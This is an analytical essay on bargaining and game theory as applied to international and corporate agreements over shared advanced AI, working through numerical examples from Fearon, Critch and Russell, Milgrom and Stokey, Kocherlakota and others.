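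Their main examples are trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became their staunchest defender. This fits the theory, but four reforms that went ahead can't show how often uncertainty stops one. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment in the same journal, questions how often voters would repeal a reform once it was in place. Reform encourages people to move into activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved will vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge at the start. A joint AI project might gain supporters in the same way, as companies and ministries came to depend on it.

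### Vetoes and side payments

Not knowing who will lose does less harm when everyone has a veto. The first reform would fail even if people knew, because the forty losers would veto it. In the second example, everyone can agree only because they don't know who will lose. A deal that everyone would accept with full knowledge has no losers, so as long as people know how many will lose, they know they are safe and have no reason to block it.

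A majority of states cannot force another state to sign a treaty. The voting problem is therefore more likely to arise inside each state, where legislators, ministries and companies may all have to support the agreement, or inside a joint project that makes later decisions by majority vote.

Compensation can also save the first reform. If the forty sure winners pay 0.6 each in advance, each of the other sixty receives 0.4, which more than covers the third of a unit they expect to lose, and all 100 now favour the reform. Alternatively, everyone could agree that the winners will compensate the losers later. Sixty winners paying 0.8 each could give the forty losers 1.2 each, which would leave everybody 0.2 better off. But by then the sixty winners would be a majority and could vote to stop paying, which Fernandez and Rodrik give as a reason such schemes may fail. Paying in advance avoids this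 problem, but it requires people who already know they will gain and have something to pay with. If the gains from AI are uncertain and still to come, the parties may only be able to offer promises, which brings back the commitment problem.

### When it pays to wait

People who can decide for themselves may still prefer to put off an agreement they expect to benefit from. The classic treatment is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). A developer can wait a year to build on a wilderness, but can't restore it after building. If people will know more about its value later, preserving it now is worth more than today's estimates suggest, even to someone indifferent to risk.

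Suppose two governments are considering a permanent merger of their AI programmes. It is equally likely that both will gain 30 or that both will lose 20, so signing now is worth 5 to each on average. In a year they will know which it is, but each would lose 2 from the delay. If they wait, they will sign only if the news is good, so waiting is worth an average of 15 minus the 2 lost to delay, or 13. Both governments therefore postpone the merger, even though each expects to gain from signing now.

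This is consistent with Forethought's argument against waiting, which concerns news about who will win. Suppose one government will gain 30 from the merger and the other will lose 20, with even odds as to which. Signing now is still worth 5 to each on average. After the news, the loser will refuse unless the winner compensates it with at least 20, so waiting no longer helps both avoid a bad deal. Governments therefore have reason to wait for news about whether a project will work at all, but to sign before they learn which side it will favour. A test of a real AI system might well provide both kinds of news.

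Refusing to sign may be as irreversible as signing, because if a race leaves one power in control, the other can't go back to the earlier negotiations. The extra value that Arrow and Fisher found in preservation comes from keeping options open, and a limited agreement could keep more of them open than refusing would. Forethought considers deals that cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and clauses that would let a future AI model, agreed on by the parties, void a badly conceived deal. But if a deal is short, a party that has grown stronger will get better terms at renewal. Both sides may then race to grow stronger, and the first deal could unravel before it expires.

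### Writing terms for the unknown

In the models so far, the parties know what they are dividing. If only a few outcomes are possible and the parties can describe them all, they can write a clause for each. But advanced AI may produce kinds of wealth and power that no negotiator can yet describe.

Forethought gives the example of the radio spectrum. In the early twentieth century, nobody could legally own any of it, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. The first US auction raised more than $600 million. Two countries that had agreed in 1900 to share their national wealth would probably not have thought to mention radio frequencies. It is similarly unclear whether the resources that AI opens up will be auctioned, given to citizens or kept in common ownership, and different deals would be enforceable in each case.

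If the contract leaves something out, the parties have to settle it later, when they know who is stronger. A party that fears being the weaker one has good reason to insist on precise terms now, but nobody may be able to write them. The parties could agree on an objective instead of a list of outcomes. The weights in Critch's model, for instance, would apply to situations that nobody had foreseen. But each side would still need a utility function that ranked those situations properly, and specifying one is much the same problem as writing precise terms. Forethought suggests that an AI arbiter could settle wagers on open moral questions, but concedes that the parties would have to negotiate over which model to use and how to word the question.

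### What a willingness to sign gives away

In all these cases, neither side has known more than the other. A deal becomes much harder if one side knows more about its own strength. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth 100, racing costs nothing, and neither company minds risk. Company A knows its own chance of winning, while B knows only that A's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

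B would lose on average by offering an even split, even though that would give it the 50 it expects from the race. A will accept only if its chance of winning is below 50 per cent. If A accepts, its chance is 25 per cent on average and B's is 75, so B gets 50 when the race would have brought it 75 on average. Offering A less doesn't help. If B offers 20, A accepts only if its chance is below 20 per cent, and B keeps 80 when the race would have brought it 90 on average. B loses on average from any offer that A would accept, so it makes none.

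Economists call this adverse selection. The hidden fact is the odds themselves, so A's eagerness to settle is a reason for B to refuse. In Fearon's bargaining problem, by contrast, one side's hidden cost of fighting did not affect what the other could win by fighting.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a general version. Suppose traders have already shared their risks as well as they can, and agree on how to interpret any evidence. If they then receive private information, it can't lead them to a trade that any of them strictly prefers to not trading, provided that everyone knows that everyone accepts the trade, everyone knows that they know it, and so on.

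They illustrate it with two traders considering a one-dollar bet on an event, with the first trader betting that it will happen. There are five possible signals:

| Signal | Chance of this signal and the event | Chance of this signal and no event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

The first trader can't tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. The second can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose signal 3 occurs. The first trader knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, and so gives the event a probability of 2/3. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and so gives the event a probability of 1/3. If they reason no further, both accept the bet.

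But the traders can reason further. The second trader would recognise signal 1 and refuse the bet, because that signal favours the event. So if the first trader sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for the first trader, who should therefore refuse. By the same reasoning, the second trader should refuse on "4 or 5". So when the first trader sees "3 or 4" and the second accepts, the signal must be 3. The odds are even at signal 3, so neither trader expects to gain, and any dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

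Talking about a bet can have the same effect. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, model two people who start from the same assumptions and know what kind of evidence the other might have. In their model, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough private information to make it unacceptable. Long negotiations over who should get what if one side wins could remove the ignorance that made a deal attractive.

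The theorem doesn't rule out insurance, because it applies only to traders who have no risks left to share. Two risk-averse powers in a race have a lot of risk to share. Suppose A would accept an even split whenever its chance of winning was at most t. If A accepts, its chance averages t/2 and B's averages 1 − t/2. If B has the same preferences, it will accept if 1 − t/2 is at most t, so t must be at least two thirds.

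Risk-neutral companies have a t of one half, so the deal fails. In Forethought's race for 10,000 units, parties with square-root utility have a t of about 0.70, which is just enough for a deal. With logarithmic utility, t is about 0.92, so B learns very little from A's acceptance. B then puts its own chance of winning at about 54 per cent and would settle for as little as 141 units, so it accepts 5,000. A costly race can also make the deal possible. If racing for the market worth 100 costs each company 17, a risk-neutral company with a two-thirds chance of winning will still accept 50.

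This works best if the even split is the only offer. If B concludes from a refusal that A's chance is above 92 per cent, B will settle for less than two units. A then has reason to refuse even if its chance is only even, because refusing makes it look stronger. So strong risk aversion can keep adverse selection from preventing a deal, but bluffing can still prevent one.

### Secret programmes and mistaken attacks

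Parties can also change the odds, and may do so in secret. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state becomes stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. These investments take time to produce weapons, so a rival that sees one can attack before the weapons are ready. A state that expects this won't invest, so full transparency keeps the peace. If the state can hide its programme, it may hope to present the rival with a finished weapon, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

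A much simpler game than theirs shows why such attacks can be mistaken. Suppose a state must spend 8 on a programme that brings it 10 if its rival does nothing. The rival loses 10 if it attacks and 40 if it ignores a real programme. An attack makes the programme worthless, and it does the state the same further harm whether or not there was a programme. If the rival can see what the state is doing, it will attack any programme, so the state doesn't start one.

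If the rival can't see whether the state is building, neither side can settle on a predictable choice. The state would build if it knew that the rival never attacked, and the rival would have no reason to attack if it knew that the state never built. In equilibrium, the state builds a quarter of the time, which makes attacking it and ignoring it equally bad for the rival. The rival attacks a fifth of the time, which leaves the state no better or worse off on average if it builds. Three quarters of the attacks hit a state with no programme. If the rival loses only 4 by attacking, the state builds a tenth of the time, and nine in ten attacks are mistakes. The less the rival loses by attacking, the less often the state builds in secret, so a larger share of attacks hit a state with no programme.

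Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher summarises their argument as a war over a nuclear programme that the Bush administration wrongly believed existed. David Lake, a political scientist whose own account of the war Debs and Monteiro challenge, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He called their article an important addition to bargaining theory but asked where the uncertainty was, since almost everybody, including the whole administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. If Lake is right, the invasion was a mistaken preventive war but a poor example of Debs and Monteiro's theory, in which the attacker knows that it may be wrong.

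Other critics doubt that mistaken preventive wars are common. In *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper, Schram and Yoder model a rising state whose rival doesn't know its intentions. The rising state chooses how far to challenge its rival, which also determines how much stronger it will become. The rival can do nothing, go to war, or take limited measures, which they call hassling. In their model, hassling prevents war and also lets a well-meaning state prove its intentions by holding back. They conclude that this contradicts prominent claims that states often attack harmless rising states by mistake. *Hedging for Better Bets* had similarly found that limited containment makes cooperative signals more credible, so that preventive war is rational only when the rising state's goals are known to conflict with its rival's. Fuerst argues in a dissertation that rising states have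 strong incentives to reassure their rivals, and that this often works.

These results are more convincing about hidden intentions than about hidden programmes, because a state can reassure its rival by holding back only if the rival can see that it has done so. Limited responses, such as hassling a rising state, can also backfire. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, finds that when the rising state doesn't know how well its rival can hassle it, being better at hassling can sometimes leave the rival worse off.

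Burdette and Demelash think that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A partner in a joint AI project can also leave, and would lose much less by doing so than by going to war. It may leave because it suspects another partner of running a secret project, and Forethought warns that the technologies needed to break away from a deal might be easy to build up in secret. The simple game implies that the easier it is to leave, the more often partners will abandon others who were keeping to the agreement. Inspections or a partial suspension might prevent some of these mistakes, as long as the partners could see enough of each other's work to tell whether anyone was hiding a project.

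## What if the parties disagree about who will gain?

Inspections can help when governments disagree because one of them is hiding something. But two governments can look at the same evidence, hear each other out, and still make different forecasts. Such disagreement can prevent a deal, because two sides that both expect to win a contest may together demand more than there is to share. It can also make a deal more attractive, because two principals designing a shared AI can write terms that favour whoever turns out to be right, and each will expect to benefit.

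### When both sides expect to win

In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) shows that when two sides disagree about their relative strength, a bargaining range exists whichever of them is right, but they can't agree on where it is. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and A would win 70 per cent of the time if strong and 30 per cent if weak. If A is strong, both would prefer a share for A of 60 to 80 to fighting. If A is weak, that range is 20 to 40. But if A is sure it is strong and B is sure A is weak, A will demand at least 60 and B will concede at most 40.

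The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this mutual optimism one of the best-known explanations of war, and the Russian and Japanese estimates of 1904 seem to fit it. Two AI companies that each gave themselves a 90 per cent chance of finishing first would fit it too. Political scientists disagree about whether rational parties could end up fighting for this reason.

### Can rational opponents both choose to fight?

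Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism can't lead rational countries to war, for the same reason that Milgrom and Stokey's traders refuse to bet. In Fey and Ramsay's example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher roll wins. Each is tempted to play with a 4, 5 or 6, but if the other also plays only with those numbers, a 4 can't win. Once both rule out a 4, a 5 can't win either, and two players with a 6 would only tie and lose their fees, so neither plays.

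By the same reasoning, an opponent's willingness to fight suggests that one's own chances of winning are worse than one thought. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause a war if both sides started from the same assumptions, both know that war is about to begin, and either can still choose a settlement. The proof holds even if leaders ignore unwelcome news.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to the third condition. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and fighting does each side damage worth a quarter of the prize, so that war is worth 0.25 to each. A settlement gives the first side 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second side would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's game the first can choose the settlement and the second must accept it. Anyone can turn down a bet, but a state that wants to avoid a war normally has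 to offer its opponent something at least as good as fighting.

Slantchev and Tarar therefore return to the take-it-or-leave-it bargaining of Fearon's model, but they make the opponent's strength, rather than its costs, unknown to the proposer. Suppose 100 is at stake, war costs each side 10, and the opponent would win either 75 or 25 per cent of the time. The proposer can offer 65, which satisfies even a strong opponent, or 15, which satisfies only a weak one. The low offer leaves the proposer better off on average if it believes the chance of a strong opponent is below about 71 per cent. If the proposer believes this and the opponent is in fact strong, the opponent rejects the low offer and war follows, which Slantchev and Tarar count as mutual optimism.

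They also explain why the dice game is a poor guide to a crisis. A gambler with a good hand wants to look weak so that others will bet, but a state wants to look strong, whether or not it is, so that others will concede. Others therefore learn much less from a threat to fight than from an offer to bet.

In their reply, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) object that this result is true by definition, because Slantchev and Tarar call the proposer optimistic exactly when it is hopeful enough to make the risky low offer. They also point out that once the proposer has decided on that offer, greater optimism makes war less likely. The offer leads to war only if the opponent is strong, so if the chance of a strong opponent falls from 70 to 10 per cent, so does the chance of war. Fey and Ramsay try four definitions of mutual optimism and find none under which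 it is both necessary and sufficient for war.

A company can start an AI race without its rival's consent, so models in which either side can act alone seem closer to the shared AI case. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, study such models and find that even two pessimists may fight. In a version of their example, peace gives each state 50 out of 100, and each loses 10 by fighting. One state in three has a hidden weakness. A sound state beats a weak one 65 per cent of the time, and all other fights are even. A sound state that doesn't know its rival's type has an average chance of winning of 55 per cent, so war is worth 45 to it and it prefers peace.

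But suppose a sound state expects every other sound state to attack. Its own decision then matters only if its rival doesn't attack, and in that case the rival must have the weakness. War against a weak rival is worth 55, so it attacks too. When two sound states meet, they fight a war worth 40 to each, although both would have preferred peace. The same game has another equilibrium in which nobody attacks, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. A partner in a joint AI project might reason in the same way, and take the others' willingness to stay as evidence that they have no better alternative.

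Agreement also depends on what the parties are hiding. If they agree on the odds of winning and hide only how much a war would harm them, they can divide the prize in proportion to those odds, which everyone prefers to fighting however great the harm would be. If they are hiding their strength, there may be no division that everyone is sure to accept. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay prove that when war would do the parties little harm, every procedure for reaching a voluntary agreement then carries some risk of war. This is discouraging for a joint project whose members would lose little by leaving.

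Most of this debate is about optimism that comes from private information. If two parties know each other's forecasts and each thinks the other is wrong, neither learns anything from the other's willingness to compete, so the reasoning in the dice game doesn't apply. The case against mutual optimism is therefore weakest when the parties disagree openly. Fey and Ramsay accept that war may be possible again if the two sides start from different assumptions.

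### Turning the disagreement into a bet

Critch assumes this sort of disagreement and finds a use for it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same result with an example about cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon see a cake and must decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and both know all of this.

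An even split is worth 20 to each. But the robot could give Alice the whole cake if it is red, and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this rule, and so does Bob. By their own estimates, both do better than by sharing.

A robot that gives fixed weights to their interests can't follow this rule, because it ignores the colour. It always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is between those values.

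Critch's theorem describes the policies that can. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would give one principal more without giving the other less, with each principal judging by its own beliefs. The theorem says that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always picks the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂].

E₁[U₁] is the utility principal 1 would expect from the action, given what the machine has seen so far. It depends on what the machine will do later, so the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. P₁ is the probability that principal 1's original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed, given the actions it took. E₂[U₂] and P₂ are the same quantities for principal 2. The machine judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and it gives more weight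 to the principal whose beliefs predicted its observations better. If the two have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂ and the weights never change.

The proof models the machine as unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, principal 1's beliefs are correct and only principal 1's utility counts. In the other, the same is true of principal 2. The starting weights act as the initial probabilities of the two worlds. Each observation makes one world more likely by the ordinary rules of evidence, and because each world has its own goal, the machine's goal shifts too. Critch is clear that this is only a mathematical device. Being right about the cake doesn't make Alice more deserving, but the two owners have to reward accurate predictions if they want to make every attractive bet.

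Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. The table shows them rescaled to add up to 1.

| What the robot can do | Score with equal weights | Score after seeing a red cake |
|---|---|---|
| Give Alice the whole cake | 15 | 27 |
| Cut it in half | 20 | 20 |
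| Give Bob the whole cake | 15 | 3 |

Before it sees the colour, the robot would cut the cake in half. Afterwards it gives all of it to Alice. Bob would have had half if they had agreed to share the cake, so this agreement has left him worse off. If the robot then makes a second, independent observation on which they disagree just as much, and Alice is right again, the weights will be 81 to 1 in her favour.

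This bet is the opposite of the insurance in Forethought's model, where two powers with the same odds sign a deal to make their outcomes more equal. Alice and Bob also dislike risk, since a whole cake is worth less than twice as much to them as half a cake, but they accept the bet because they disagree so much. If each were only 60 per cent sure of the colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them and they would do better to share.

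### A bet instead of a race

The same device might help the two AI companies that each expect to finish first. Suppose that the winner of a race gets 100, that racing costs each company 20, and that neither minds risk. If each company thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 90 − 20 = 70 from racing. Together they would need 140 to agree not to race, so no fixed division of the 100 would satisfy both.

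Suppose both companies accept a test, such as a comparison of their designs by outside engineers, as a fair sign of who would have won. They could build one system together and agree that it will serve whichever company does better on the test. Each expects 90 from this deal, and neither uses up resources on a race. So although their disagreement rules out every fixed division, they can still agree to one that depends on who is right.

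The bet helps the companies only if they can find out, without racing, who would have won. They may also try to influence the test that settles it. Critch and Russell assume that the principals do nothing once the machine is running. They leave the more realistic case, in which the principals keep acting, to later work.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Critch calls the assumption of open disagreement critical. If Alice learns that Bob has visited the bakery, she should treat his forecast as information instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but he has no procedure for such a trade. A government may find it hard to tell whether its rival is stubborn or has better information.

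The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, with weights of 1 and 0, yet Bob would never agree to build it. The starting weights each party will accept depend on what it could get without a deal, which the theorem leaves out. The parties still have to bargain over these weights, and Critch notes that Alice might exaggerate how well she would do on her own to get a higher weight.

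Alice might also lie about her beliefs. Suppose she still thinks a red cake 90 per cent likely but tells the robot 50 per cent, while Bob reports honestly and the starting weights stay equal. If the cake is red, the weights become 5 to 1 in her favour and she gets all of it. If it is green, they become 5 to 9, which is close enough to equal that the robot cuts the cake in half. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she were honest, because she gets half of a green cake instead of nothing. Bob expects only 18, so he would have done better to insist on an even split from the start. A treaty that adjusted governments' influence according to the forecasts they reported would give them the same reason to lie.

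Critch and Russell add that such terms could make negotiations more successful only if the principals are still willing to honour the contract after it has settled their bets. Bob, who now has a tenth of the weight, may well want to leave.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

There is also a moral objection to the bet. Alice and Bob both prefer it to sharing, but only because each thinks the other is wrong, and they can't both be right. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. When people want the same thing for contradictory reasons, it is doubtful that their agreement alone makes it good for the group.

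*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a stricter test of when a change that everyone prefers counts as an improvement. People often trade because their tastes differ, and most economists approve because tastes can't be mistaken. But beliefs can be, so a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is making an error. The test therefore also requires that there be some single belief that, if everyone held it, would lead them all to prefer the change.

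The cake bet fails this test. If both thought that the chance of a red cake was q, the bet would be worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. Alice would prefer it to sharing only if q were above two thirds, and Bob only if q were below one third. Whatever the true odds, the bet gives them 30 in total, while an even split gives them 40. Forethought's insurance deal passes because the two powers already share a belief under which both gain.

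Critch's reasoning suggests the reply that the terms have to attract the parties as they are, or there will be no shared system. The comparison with an even split assumes that the parties would otherwise have shared, but the two AI companies would have raced. If both thought that the first company had a chance q of winning, the bet would be worth 100q to that company and a race would be worth 100q − 20. The second company would also gain 20 by betting instead of racing. Both prefer the bet to the race at any shared odds, so the bet passes the test. Whether a bet over a shared AI is spurious therefore depends on what would happen without it, and the objection is much weaker when the alternative is a damaging race.

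The test may also be too strict for parties that can't put definite odds on the future, which probably include most governments thinking about advanced AI. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that requiring a single set of shared probabilities may rule out too much in such cases. The test's inventors also didn't intend it as a guide to policy. Gilboa said in a 2015 interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management that they wanted only to give economists reasons to rethink their usual methods.

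But passing the test doesn't make the result any more equal. Each company will join only if it expects at least the 70 it hopes to get by racing. If the company the test favours receives s and the other receives 100 − s, each expects 0.9s + 0.1(100 − s), which reaches 70 only when s is at least 75. So any bet that persuades both companies to join will leave the loser with at most a quarter of the gains, even though it had been 90 per cent sure of getting the larger share.

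## What happens to the bargain once the gains are known?

The company that loses the test has signed away at least three quarters of the gains, and may well want to break the contract. In an insurance deal like the one Forethought proposes for the United States and China, the winner is the one tempted to break it, because it owes half of everything to a rival that can no longer threaten it. Each party decides whether to sign by averaging over the possible outcomes, but decides whether to comply once it knows the actual one. So everyone may want to sign an agreement that has no chance of lasting. A signature also reveals little if nobody can enforce the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that a state that expects no enforcement can concede the better terms at any time, with no intention of observing them.

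### Paying when nobody can make you pay

Vampire bats share blood even with unrelated bats. A bat that goes sixty hours without feeding is likely to die, so a well-fed bat feeds a hungry one and can expect the same when it goes hungry. In the lecture *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) treats this kind of food-sharing as mutual insurance agreed behind a veil of uncertainty. No court enforces the agreement, but the lucky still share because they will be unlucky again and the others can stop helping them.

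This is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that each party always does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, works out when such an agreement can provide full insurance. In each period, chance divides a fixed total between two people, independently of earlier periods. Both see the result, and the luckier one may then give part of their share to the other. If either person ever fails to make an agreed transfer, all transfers stop for good. No harsher punishment is possible in this model, because either person can do at least this well by keeping whatever they draw.

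An even split lasts if

u(half) / (1 − δ) ≥ u(most) + δV.

Here u(half) is the satisfaction from half the total, u(most) is the satisfaction from the luckiest draw, δ is the discount factor, and V is the value of living without a deal from the next period on. The left side is what the lucky person gets by sharing and staying in the deal. The right side is what they get by keeping everything once and then going without a deal.

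Forethought's smaller example, with draws of 100 and 25 and square-root utility, fits this model. An even split of 62.5 units each is worth 7.91 to both people, compared with an average of 7.5 without a deal. The winner gives up 10 − 7.91 = 2.09 by sharing today, and in return keeps an expected benefit of 0.41 in each later period. Those later benefits are worth 0.41 × δ/(1 − δ) today, which makes up for the 2.09 only if δ is at least about 0.84.

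Less patient people can still share something. At a δ of 0.8, the winner will hand over about 28 units instead of the full 37.5. Below two thirds, the winner hands over nothing. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), the later version of Kocherlakota's paper, finds more generally that the best arrangement ends in full sharing if the parties are sufficiently patient and always leaves some risk unshared if they are less patient.

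In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) study a firm and a worker who can each walk away at any time and deal on the open market instead. The best contract that neither side would choose to break keeps the wage fixed until the market moves so far that one side would quit. The wage then changes by the smallest amount that keeps that side in. If principals used the same rule to adjust how much weight a shared AI gives each of them, the weights would change only when a shift in power would otherwise make one of them leave, and only by enough to keep that principal in.

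### One draw or many

All this depends on the winner expecting to need help later. If one draw instead settles both fortunes for good, the winner would give up 2.09 in every period and get nothing back, so it stops sharing at once. This is true at any discount factor, because a more patient winner also cares more about its future losses. The eventual loser can foresee this before the draw, so the promise of an even split has no value to either side.

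Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the winner is redrawn with a fixed probability each period and otherwise stays the same. The table shows how patient the winner must be to keep to an even split. The last column uses the stakes from Forethought's main example, 10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser, with logarithmic utility.

| Chance of a fresh draw each period | Lowest δ, stakes of 100 and 25 | Lowest δ, stakes of 10,000 and 1 |
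|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 0% | none is enough | none is enough |

Risk aversion does much to keep the parties sharing once the gains are known. A reasonably patient party with logarithmic utility would honour an even split even if there were only a one per cent chance that its advantage would be reversed. Kocherlakota also finds that full sharing is easier to sustain when people are more risk-averse. But risk aversion does not restrain a party that can no longer lose.

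Which row describes a shared AI depends on where the advantage comes from. If the principals compete through successive models and products, this year's leader may be behind in two years, so fresh draws come often. Differences in how well countries use the technology probably last longer. A decisive strategic advantage belongs in the bottom row by definition, since the loser never gets another draw. This is a problem for Forethought's argument, because the surplus from an early deal is largest when the race will leave one side with nearly everything, which is also when the winner has the least reason to honor the deal. The winner may even be able to move itself to the bottom row, if breaking the deal would let it turn a temporary lead into a permanent one.

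A deal can survive a lasting gain if the winner would lose enough of it by leaving. The example assumes that the person who drew 100 can leave with all 100. If they could leave with only 62.5 or less, they would stay and pay. Leaving would therefore have to destroy at least 37.5 per cent of what the winner holds, or at least half in the example of the United States and China.

### When the loser leaves first

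The main risk in an insurance deal is that the winner will leave rather than share its gains. But if an agreement only sets up a joint system and doesn't redistribute the gains, the loser has more reason to leave.

*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an arrangement of this second kind. It favours one of two parties, neither knows which, and either can leave at any time without penalty. Suppose each party gets 1 a year on its own. Under the agreement, the favoured party receives awards of 3 at random times, about once a year, and the other receives nothing. A party will join only if it thinks its chance of being favoured is at least one in three. Since both parties agree on how likely each is to be favoured, the agreement can start only while each one's chance is between one third and two thirds. The first award reveals who is favoured, and the other party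 leaves. The agreement therefore lasts a year on average, even though it produces 3 a year in total and the parties produce only 2 a year between them when separate.

Bowen and colleagues' main example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, set up in 1995 as a final court for trade disputes. The agreement was vague about when a country could use certain protective tariffs. The United States used them often, learned over the years that the rulings went against it, and disabled the court in 2019.

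In this model, ignorance really does hold the agreement together. Bowen and colleagues even find that slow rulings can be better than fast ones if outsiders benefit enough while the agreement lasts. (In the example, two parties with even odds would still sign if the awards came only once every 18 months, but no more slowly than that.)

However, this result depends on the terms being fixed, and the model leaves out payments between the parties. Once the favoured party is known, it could pay the other 1.2 a year to stay. It would keep 1.8, which is more than the 1 it would get alone, so it has good reason to pay. A principal that cannot run a shared AI without its partners would be in this position, and learning who had gained might then lead to new terms without ending the project. A principal that could run the AI alone would not have this reason to pay.

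### Why longer deals are harder to strike

Longer agreements may help fresh draws and future dealings keep people honest, but Fearon argues that they can also be harder to reach. States find a deal easier to enforce when they care about the future, can spot cheating quickly, gain little from it and would lose a lot without the deal. But they have to choose a deal first, and caring about the future makes that harder.

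In his model, two states must settle on one of two possible deals, which they rank in opposite ways. A state gets x per year under the deal it prefers and a smaller amount under the other, and the gap between the two deals is d. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and loses c₁ or c₂ per year while there is no agreement. They discount the future at a rate r, which is close to zero for patient states. Getting the better deal is worth d/r, because the difference continues for ever. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay is

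d / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − d]).

In an example Fearon gives, d is 1, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and r is 10 per cent. The average delay is then one year. If r were 1 per cent, it would be ten years, because greater patience makes what a state can gain by holding out ten times larger but leaves the yearly loss from waiting unchanged. For the same reason, states should agree sooner if the gains will last only for a fixed time, as when central banks cooperate to steady a currency.

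This seems to contradict Brennan and Buchanan, who thought that people agree more easily on long-lasting rules because they can't foresee how those rules will affect them. I think the two views are compatible, because their argument applies to general rules whose beneficiaries are hard to predict, while everyone can see who benefits from a larger share. A government may have no idea whether advanced AI will strengthen it and still know that 52 per cent of the votes is better than 48. Not knowing who will gain from the technology doesn't make such a government more willing to compromise on its share, and a permanent agreement gives it more reason to hold out.

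Fearon's result shows what could go wrong more than what is likely to happen, because his model allows only two possible deals. When parties can propose any compromise and know how much each would lose without a deal, the standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When they don't know this, predictions differ, and some models still produce long standoffs in which a party that could manage without a deal delays to prove it.

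He also finds that a change in strength changes which deals can last. The more a state would lose without a deal, the worse the terms it will accept. So after one side has gained strength, the deals that both would keep are closer to what that side wants, whatever they originally signed.

### Review clauses and staged terms

Negotiators who foresee this can plan to renegotiate the terms. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that learn how an agreement divides its gains only by living under it. The less they know at the start, the more they benefit from agreeing for a limited period and then renegotiating. The advantage shrinks if outcomes vary a lot for unrelated reasons, because states then learn little about the agreement itself from experience. Koremenos argues that the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced this kind of uncertainty and dealt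 with it this way. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, similarly argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn what their commitments entail.

A reader's summary, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), makes explicit that the new terms in the model reflect what the parties have learned but not any change in their bargaining power. The theory therefore explains how the parties might correct a bad guess about the gains, but not what happens when those gains have made one of them stronger.

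The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a mild version of such a clause. Once the treaty has been in force for thirty years, any party entitled to attend its regular meetings may call for a review conference (text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1975). The treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Antarctic Treaty*, 2013), so this right began in 1991. Forethought suggests that the clause arguably made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would turn out to be.

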